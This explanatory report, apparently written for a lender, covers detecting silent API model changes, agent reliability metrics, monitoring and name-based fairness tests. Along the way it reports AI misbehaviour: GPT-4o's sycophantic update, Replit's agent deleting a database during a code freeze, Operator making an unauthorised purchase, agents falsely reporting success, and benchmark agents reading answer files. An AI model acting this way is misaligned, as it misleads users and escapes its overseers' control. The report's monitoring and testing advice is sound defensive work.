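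The method also depends on suppliers' cooperation. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there. A supplier could also recognise the monitoring prompt and answer it with the old model, although it would risk a scandal if anyone noticed.

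### Inputs on which the model is nearly undecided

A follow-up study needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. If z₁ and z₂ are the model's raw scores for those tokens and T is the temperature, the first token's chance of beating the second is

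1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

Suppose two tokens have tied scores and a small update raises the first token's score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, its chance rises from 50% to 50.5%, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 88%. If the first token had instead led by a full point, its chance at the low temperature would have been practically 100% before and after the update. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit if the top scores are tied (apart from rare kinds of change) and vanishes if one token leads.

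Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and variation between servers make near-ties behave like exact ones. To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, this method worked on 78% of the 131 endpoints tried.

The monitor then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs, and at every later check it collects three more from each. If an input used to give two answers equally often, three identical replies suggest a change. This would also happen by chance a quarter of the time, so the monitor averages over several inputs. On a larger version of the earlier benchmark, this method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

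In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The public changelog of the provider Together AI confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a model twice the size.

Neither method shows whether a change is good or bad. On one endpoint in the hourly study, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had changed how its software splits text into tokens. Few customers would have noticed. A supplier might also make a model better on average but worse for customers who write in broken English, and a monitor that sends only the letter "x" can't detect who gains or loses. The lender should therefore rerun its test questions as soon as there is an alarm, including the matched sets that compare replies to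 men and women.

### OpenAI's flattering update

Suppliers can miss serious changes in their own models. On 24–25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff watched early use and feedback for two days and could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt to limit the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

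The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of replies that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that limited flattery.

Before release, the update did well in standard tests, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of everyone else. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and released the update anyway. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied heavily on users' approval, which flattery tends to increase.

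OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but said it would announce even subtle updates in future.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

OpenAI identified its problem within days, partly because the update reached so many users at once. A fault that affects a few requests at a time is harder to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults, which overlapped in August 2025 on the systems that run its Claude models.

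| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs | 4 September, reaching most platforms by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English replies, and obvious errors in some code | 2 September |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August | A software bug sometimes discarded the most probable next token | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

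The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server.

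Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

Anthropic's tests didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. An average can hide such a fault. If the wrong server cut the share of correct answers from 95% to 80%, the overall share would fall by only 0.12 percentage points with 0.8% of requests affected, and by 2.4 points with 16% affected, as in the worst hour. Even if that hour's rate had lasted all week, the lender's 1,000 weekly test replies would have had about a 60% chance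 of revealing the decline.

Privacy controls slowed the investigation because they restricted engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints surged on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing those systems can reveal routing faults, which a test on a separate internal server would miss. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters and promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

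### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar episode followed in 2026, but this time the faults lay in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Users preferred better answers, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
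- On 26 March, it began clearing the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made this happen again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. This reduced the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

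The API was unaffected, so a monitor that queried the models directly would have missed the problem. The lender's assistant could fail in the same way if staff shortened its instructions or stored less of each conversation. Test questions should therefore go through the complete assistant, and some should be asked after a long pause.

Anthropic's internal checks failed for a different reason in each case. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results, but the company judged the time saved worthwhile. Two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug from staff, who needed more than a week to find its cause. The limit on length passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

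Some of the outside evidence came from a user's own records. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't verify all of her claims, but the symptoms she reported closely match the faults it describes.

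Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the product's standing instructions, and would gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality.

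## Measuring whether agents act reliably

Claude Code is an agent, so when its quality fell in spring 2026, it made worse changes to users' files as well as giving worse answers. The lender's agent could similarly damage customer records or pay out the wrong amount.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

As the first section explained, two agents with the same success rate can fail in different ways. Suppose both complete 90% of their tasks. The steady agent always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing on any task. Two measures, both averaged over tasks, tell them apart:

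pass@k = the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds

pass^k = the chance that all k runs of a task succeed

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% (0.9^8) |

Pass@k suits work where somebody can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing code that has to pass a test. Pass^k is more useful for the lender's agent, which gets one attempt at each application, because a correct second run would not undo a mistaken payment. To estimate pass^k, testers calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, both runs succeed in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, so pass^2 is about 62%.

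### Twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues define twelve metrics for their four properties of reliability, which the first section introduced. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Property | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average Jensen-Shannon divergence between two runs' shares of each type of action |
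| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's, divided by the longer sequence's length |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy when tools fail / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with renamed fields or new data formats / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
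| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success, across bands of confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that the agent was more confident in a success than in a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
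| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, among tasks with a violation |

Suppose the lender's agent fetches a bank statement, checks income, requests the score and approves the loan. On a second run, it requests the score before checking income. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the action-mix metric is 1. Turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order metric is 0.5.

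An agent can also score well on calibration but poorly on discrimination, or the reverse. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its confidence to choose which applications to check.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. Safety has a separate score:

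safety = 1 − chance of a violation × average severity of violations

Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### The outcome formula and its correction

The February 2026 version of the paper had a faulty formula for outcome consistency. It divided the sample variance of a task's results by p(1 − p), where p is the task's success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. The researchers intended p(1 − p) as the largest variance possible at that success rate. But the sample variance of K pass-or-fail results is always K/(K − 1) × p(1 − p), so the ratio is K/(K − 1) for every task with mixed results. With five runs, each of these tasks scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised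 to 0. A task scored 1 only if all its runs agreed, so the metric was the share of tasks with unanimous results.

Four readers noticed the error. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, attributes it to using the sample variance instead of the variance of the observed runs. But the denominator was also wrong. For pass-or-fail results, the variance of the observed runs is exactly p(1 − p), so changing only the numerator would have given every mixed task a score of 0. The final paper divides by 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail task can have, which gives a score of (2p − 1)².

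With five runs, a task now scores 1 for five successes, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. Over many runs, the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the lender should read this metric alongside accuracy.

The score still depends on the number of runs, because a few runs can agree by luck. The erratic agent would average 0.71 with five runs and 0.76 with three. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the customer-service test τ-bench, 13 agents scored between 0.31 and 0.77 in March 2026 under the old formula. Higher scores since then may reflect a different formula or number of runs rather than progress.

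### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

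The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, had GPT-4o reword the instructions, and made some tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. GPT-4o also read the trajectories and recorded any rules the agent had broken, so the safety scores may contain the judge-model errors described earlier.

The table compares an early model, Claude 3 Haiku, with two recent ones, GPT-5.2 (without extended reasoning) and GPT-5.5. The τ-bench figures come from the tracker's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The other figures come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

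| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench: overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench: outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench: discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GAIA: accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| GAIA: overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GAIA: outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
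| GAIA: discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku tied for the highest outcome consistency of all 15 models because it failed so regularly. Across models, agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

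Most models coped well with failing tools but varied in how they handled reworded instructions. The fault test was mild, however. It introduced a fault in 20% of calls. According to the published pseudocode, the test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. About one fault in ten would therefore have reached the agent, affecting about 2% of all calls.

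GPT-4o flagged at least one rule violation in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's runs on τ-bench, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common type of violation across all models, which matters for a lender whose agent can start payments.

### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The tracker's averages over both benchmarks seem to support this. Accuracy rises from 16.7% for the lowest-ranked agent to 74.6% for the highest-ranked one, while overall reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87.

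But the two scales aren't comparable, since an agent that fails five tasks in six already gets 0.69 for reliability. The difference between the gains in accuracy and reliability is smaller when each is measured as a share of the remaining shortfall. Between those two agents, failures fall by 70% and the gap to perfect reliability falls by 58%. Accuracy and overall reliability are also correlated across the 15 agents, at about 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from how the Brier score is calculated. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability score rises as it gets more tasks right, even though its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish successes from failures.

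Pass^k gives a more favourable picture than outcome consistency. The paper describes five runs per task, but the τ-bench scores in the table fit three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and its outcome consistency score means that 5 of the 26 tasks had mixed results. GPT-5.2 had 6 mixed tasks and Claude 3 Haiku had 7, so the number fell by only two in two years. But GPT-5.5 must have passed 18 or 19 tasks on all three runs, compared with 12 or 13 for GPT-5.2 and at most 3 for Claude 3 Haiku, which is a large improvement for anyone who needs an agent to succeed every time.

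The GAIA results support the claim better. GPT-5.5 answered almost twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was only slightly higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.58. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. However, its overall reliability score is 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the version of GPT-5.2 in the table, though nearly all of this increase came from robustness.

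Two benchmarks are too few to establish a general trend, especially when one has only 26 tasks. Even if an agent got the same result every time it repeated a task, a success rate of 80% on 26 tasks would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range of tasks. They also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and results might differ with another. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns more generally that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. A difference between two agents may come from a few tasks that happen to suit one of them.

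GAIA had other problems, which the Princeton team has since fixed. The agents could open a file containing the answers, and some went straight to websites that host them. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name. Models may behave differently when there are signs of a test, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

In *New Paper*, a blog post on the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. Reliability might also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, which they think would take 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. For a lender with 1,000 applications a month, that means between one failure a month and one about every eight years.

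They add that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt this forecast because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The AI data company Toloka found a different pattern of failure when it graded more than 75,000 runs by 18 models on about 1,000 private business tasks, as de la Gueronniere (2026) reports in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. The best model reliably completed about half the tasks. Failures were consistent rather than erratic, and different models failed on the same tasks without detecting their errors. If this holds for loan applications, repeating a run or asking a second model to check it would miss many errors. Toloka sells evaluation services and has an interest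 in finding such problems, but its test covers far more tasks than the Princeton study.

The evidence shows that accuracy can't replace the other metrics, because models with similar accuracy differ in consistency and in how well they detect their own errors. It's still unclear how fast reliability is improving. In late November 2026, the newest model on the tracker was from May, so the lender needs to run its own tests on the agent it uses. Staff could choose 100 past applications, run each five times in a copy of the lender's systems, and report pass^5 alongside the average.

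### What a trace should record

Once the agent is in use, staff depend on its trace, the stored log of a trajectory. A transcript of the agent's messages is not enough to reconstruct what happened. For each application, the lender's trace should include:

- the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools
- every tool call in order, with the exact inputs, the time and the cost
- what each tool returned, including errors and repeated attempts
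- the affected records before and after each change
- any approval by a person, with the name and what that person saw
- the agent's final message and the outcome recorded in the lender's systems

Suppose the agent approves a loan based on a monthly income of $6,000, but the applicant earns $600. If the trace contains the bank's reply, staff can see whether the bank sent the wrong figure or the agent misread it. Without the reply, they can see only that the approval was wrong. Staff can use version numbers to find other applications that the same faulty setup processed.

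The lender shouldn't rely on the agent's written reasons to explain why the agent acted as it did. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, a model's explanations never mentioned the race or gender signals that had changed its decisions. Traces contain payslips and bank statements, so the lender has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

### Checking the result instead of the agent's report

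An agent may report that it has sent a letter even though the email system rejected it. Arize's *Agent reliability*, a guide from a supplier of monitoring software, therefore judges success by the changed record or the verified action. It counts the agent's final message as evidence only when the message itself is the task.

τ-bench works this way. It compares the airline's database after the conversation with the database that a correct agent would have left, and ignores whether the agent claims to have succeeded. The lender has no such answer key for a live application, but it can check conditions that should hold every time. The payment must match the approved amount, the applicant must have received one payment and not two, and no other customer's record may have changed. Ordinary software can run these checks within seconds, without a language model.

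An agent can reach the correct final state and still break a rule on the way. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has supplied a booking reference. The caller was the right person, but the same shortcut could let someone who guessed a reference change the booking. The lender should therefore check the steps as well, for instance by using the trace to confirm that the income check came back before the approval.

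### Limits on what the agent may do

Two incidents from the first section show the weakness of controls that depend on the agent's cooperation. Replit's assistant deleted the database despite the ban in July 2025, during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to change the software), according to news reports that Rabanser and colleagues cite. Earlier that year, Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist without authorisation.

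Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have revealed both weaknesses before release. Testing harm severity, or rewording the ban on deletion, might have exposed Replit's problem. Compliance tests or a comparison of Operator's paths across runs might have caught it making payments without confirmation. The team didn't test either product, so this is a judgement in hindsight. Tests can also miss rare failures. If an agent makes a deletion once in 1,000 runs, a test of 130 runs has only a 12% chance of revealing it.

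A limit outside the model works even when the agent ignores its instructions. An assistant whose account can read the live database but not delete from it can't repeat the Replit incident. A payment system that requires a code from the customer's phone can block a purchase like Operator's if the agent can't read the code. The lender could let its agent approve loans up to $5,000, require a loan officer's signature above that, and give it access to one applicant's file at a time. Backups matter too, because some permitted actions will be mistakes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability to the properties that testers should measure in systems that act on their surroundings.

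These limits slow the work and don't catch every error. The agent could still approve a bad $4,000 loan, and loan officers who sign hundreds of approvals a day may stop reading them. The lender should reserve the strictest limits for actions that are costly or impossible to reverse.

### Alarms while the agent runs

Alarms cover behaviour that the limits permit but staff would want to examine. Agents often vary the order of their steps, so an alarm for every unusual sequence would sound constantly. Alarms for specific events are more useful, such as the agent requesting a payment before the identity check or calling the same tool ten times in a row.

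An unusually high cost can be a sign that an agent is stuck or has taken on work nobody requested. If the lender handles 1,000 applications a month and flags any that costs more to process than 99.5% of past ones, it should expect about five alerts a month when nothing is wrong. It can also pause any run that reaches ten times the usual cost, which would stop an endless loop overnight.

The share of cases that the agent refers to people should have an upper and a lower limit. If it normally refers 200 of 1,000 applications a month, the number should fall between about 175 and 225 in 95% of months if only chance is at work. A rise to 260 might mean that a document format has changed. A fall to 140 might mean that the agent has become more efficient, or that it has started deciding difficult cases it used to refer, so staff should review a sample of its approvals.

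Rabanser and colleagues treat the design of such monitors as an open problem. A second language model can watch for faults that nobody wrote a rule for, but it may share the agent's weaknesses. Fixed rules are dependable but miss new kinds of failure. Researchers also don't know which signals best predict that a run is about to go wrong. The lender therefore has to test its alarms on past traces, including some in which staff have planted errors.

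## Testing whether agents treat groups differently

An agent could process every loan application competently and still ask applicants with foreign names for more paperwork. The lender can test for this the same way it tests its chat assistant, by submitting the same application under different names and comparing the agent's actions.

### From fair words to unfair actions

A language model that gives men and women equally good advice about loans may still treat their applications differently when it acts as an agent, because several things come between the model's text and the agent's action.

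A cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into opposite decisions. If the agent approves applications at 70 points, it will approve a copy of an application that scores 71 and refuse one that scores 69, although nobody reading its reasons would notice the difference. Sampling adds chance, as it does to the assistant's replies, so the agent may approve a borderline application on one run and refuse it on the next. Tools can then magnify a small difference. If the agent is slightly less sure about one applicant, it may request another payslip, and she waits a week for a decision that others get the same day.

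Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, call this "masking", because equal treatment in the text can hide unequal treatment in the action. Masking is possible in principle, but their experiments did not show it in the models they tested.

Approval is only one of the outcomes the lender needs to compare.

| What can differ | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
| Approval | Share of applications the agent approves |
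| Price | Interest rate offered on identical applications |
| Documents | Number of extra documents requested |
| Delay | Time from application to decision |
| Referral | Share of applications sent to a loan officer |

### One profile under six names

AgentFairBench covers hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need care most urgently). It has 48 invented public profiles: 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 patients. The profiles contain no names, pronouns, ages or places. The software makes six versions of each by adding names that suggest white, Black and Hispanic men and women. One set might include Greg Walsh, Lakisha Washington and Jose Rodriguez.

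For each version, the model makes a yes-or-no decision and gives a score. Candidates get 0 to 100 points, loans get one of five interest-rate tiers, and patients get one of five levels of urgency. The model receives one version at a time, so it can't detect the test by comparing near-identical files, as models did in Vohra and Ravikiran's study.

The benchmark adds one of five instructions to each request:

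- **Direct:** decide directly.
- **Reasoning:** reason step by step before deciding.
- **Panel:** simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, then reach a consensus.
- **Information request:** say whether you would request one more piece of information, then give a provisional decision.
- **Length control:** an instruction about as long as the reasoning one that doesn't ask for reasoning.

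The first four are meant to represent increasing agency, but each is a single call to a model. No tools are run, the panel has only one member, and a model's requests for more information go unanswered. AgentFairBench therefore tests decisions an agent might make, but not a whole trajectory.

It uses four main measures:

flip rate = matched sets in which a group's decision differs from the reference group's / all matched sets

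score spread = average over matched sets of (highest score − lowest score)

action-rate gap = highest group's rate of favourable decisions − lowest group's rate

information-request gap = highest group's rate of requests for more information − lowest group's rate

The flip rate and the action-rate gap can differ widely. Suppose the lender tests 100 applications, each under both a man's name and a woman's name. The agent approves only the man's version of ten applications and only the woman's version of another ten. The flip rate is 20%, but the action-rate gap is zero. The agent is unreliable, but it approves men and women at the same rate overall.

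### Why six groups always look further apart than two

A tester has to know how much scores vary between identical runs before attributing a spread in scores to bias. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread across six names with the difference between two identical runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. They later found that almost all of this gap arose because six numbers usually have a wider spread than two.

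Even if an agent treats every group the same, the gap between the highest and lowest group results tends to grow by chance as more groups are compared. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by 4.1 on average.

The general formula follows from a simple observation. Let F(x) be the probability that a score is at most x. The value x lies between the lowest and highest of k scores unless all k are at or below it, which has probability F(x)^k, or all are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))^k. Adding up over every value of x gives

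average spread = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average spread is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, or about 2.25 times as large. The table shows what a tester would see with σ = 5 points and no group effect.

| Number of groups | Average spread | Compared with two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8.5 points | 1.50 |
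| 4 | 10.3 points | 1.82 |
| 6 | 12.7 points | 2.25 |
| 10 | 15.4 points | 2.73 |

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem if the tester counts every set of six decisions that are not all the same. Suppose an agent approves a weak application 10% of the time, whatever the name. Two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs include at least one disagreement 47% of the time, or 2.6 times as often. A flip rate that compares one group with one reference group avoids this problem.

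The remedy is to compare the spread in scores across groups with the spread that chance alone would produce among the same number of groups, called the noise floor. Morla and colleagues submitted identical requests two or three times, used the replicates to estimate the noise floor for six scores, and divided the observed spread by it. In hiring, for example, the scores from Anthropic's Haiku model had a spread of 11.6 points when it was told to decide directly, and the six-group noise floor was about 11.8 points, giving a ratio of 0.98. Dividing by the two-run floor of about 5.2 points would have given a ratio of 2.2. Across 40 combinations of model, task and instruction, the spread exceeded the two-run floor in 32 and the six-group floor in 10.

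AgentFairBench adapted its score measure from *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), which instead averaged the difference in scores over every pair of versions (15 pairs for six versions). If group has no effect, two versions differ on average by as much as two runs of the same version, so this measure needs no correction for the number of groups.

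### Shuffling names within a matched set

A spread shows how far apart the six scores are, but not whether the same group keeps losing. Morla and colleagues test for that separately:

1. Calculate each group's average score across all profiles.
2. Take the difference between the highest and lowest group averages.
3. Shuffle the six group labels at random within every matched set and recalculate that difference. Repeat this 10,000 times.
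4. Calculate the p-value, which is (1 + the number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

The test shuffles only within each matched set because a strong candidate scores well under any name. If group makes no difference, each of the six scores in a set was equally likely to go with any of the six names, so the test doesn't need to assume a particular distribution for the noise.

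The test can't use the score spread. If the six versions of one application score 68, 70, 71, 73, 74 and 76, the spread is 8 points whichever name goes with which score. Every shuffle gives the same spread as the real data, so the p-value is always 1, however biased the model is.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose again that the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the agent takes 3 points off everyone in one of the six groups. The average spread in a matched set rises only from 12.7 to about 13.0 points, because the penalised version usually still falls between the highest and lowest scores. But with 24 profiles and two replies to each version, chance typically moves a group's average by only about 0.7 points (5/√48), so a 3-point penalty is easy to detect by comparing averages. The methods also disagree when a model reacts strongly to names but favours a different group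 each time, because the spread is then wide but the groups have no consistent order.

### Small differences in hiring

The published results cover 7,909 decisions from June and August 2026, across 34 combinations of model, task and instruction. Haiku and the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B did all three tasks, while Anthropic's Sonnet and Fable have results only for hiring. In 11 combinations, all with Llama, the model's repeated answers varied too little to provide a usable noise floor.

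The table shows every combination in which at least one method found something. The p-values are adjusted for the 34 tests.

| Model | Task and instruction | Spread / noise floor (95% interval) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Hiring, direct | 0.97 (0.86 to 1.09) | 0.003 |
| Llama | Hiring, direct | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88) | 0.005 |
| Fable | Hiring, panel | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.15) | 0.011 |
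| Sonnet | Hiring, panel | 0.90 (0.77 to 1.12) | 0.042 |
| Llama | Hiring, reasoning | 1.89 (1.46 to 3.17) | 0.667 |
| Llama | Lending, information request | 2.40 (1.22 to 13.83) | 1.000 |

In the first four rows, the groups had a consistent order but an ordinary spread. White men's names always had the lowest average, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. The group effect was 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of the noise, so repeating a request usually changes a candidate's score more than changing the name does. In the last two rows, the spread was wide, but no group consistently gained or lost. Llama's noise varied a lot between profiles there, so the ratios are unreliable.

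In one case, the decisions differed too. When told to decide directly, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of the versions with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The ratio of 0.77 would fail the four-fifths rule, but the difference is only seven decisions out of 48.

Other results make the direction less certain. Two Haiku results in hiring narrowly missed statistical significance. White men's names came last in one, and Black men's names came last in the other, which had the largest gap between groups in the study (4.5 points). Morla and colleagues also compared their original 12 hiring profiles with the 12 they added later. White men's names came last in both sets, and they put the chance of this at 2.8%. That figure is right only if someone had picked white men in advance as the group that would come last. The chance that the same group, whichever it was, would come last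 in both sets is 1 in 6.

No group difference in lending or triage passed the shuffling test. In lending, this is partly because Haiku approved 94% of the borderline applications and even 36% of those designed to fail, which left little room for a name to change the decision. Llama separated strong applications from weak ones much better, and its results showed no consistent group order either. Most of Haiku's lending and triage tests would have detected a penalty of 0.8 standard deviations against one group about nine times in ten, but a penalty of 0.5 only about half the time. The results therefore give the lender some reassurance about large effects but not moderate ones.

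In 11 of the 23 combinations with a usable noise floor, the spread was reliably smaller than the floor. A group effect can't cause that, so the floor is probably too high in those cases, and the ratio could miss a small real difference.

The gap in information requests was also inconclusive. In hiring, Haiku asked for more information about 16.7% of the versions with Black women's names, 10.0% of those with white men's names and 8.3% of those in the three lowest groups. Shuffling the group labels often produced differences this large (p = 0.78). Llama asked far more often, in 42% to 50% of hiring requests, but also showed no clear difference between groups.

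Morla and colleagues predicted that adding agent-like steps would widen any gap. The experiment doesn't support this, because the ratio of spread to noise did not rise steadily from the direct instruction to the information request. The prediction could still hold for real agents, where an early difference can affect every later step.

### What a name signals

A name can suggest more than race and gender. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names without profiles. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also judged the Black-coded names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings, and the white-coded names in none. They assumed 95% of the Hispanic-coded names belonged to someone born abroad. A difference in how an agent treats Greg and Jamal could therefore reflect assumptions about class, and a difference between Greg and Jose could reflect assumptions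 about immigration.

White men's names could conceivably have scored low because they were hard to pronounce. The volunteers found them harder than the names of every group but one. But when the researchers dropped names with the hardest surname, Schroeder, white men's names still came last in three of the four significant results.

The profiles also have weaknesses. A loan underwriter who reviewed the lending profiles rated the sufficiency of their information at only 2.9 out of 5. A clinician objected that triage ranks patients by priority and doesn't turn anyone away, so a yes-or-no decision misrepresents the task.

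### Grading call-centre staff

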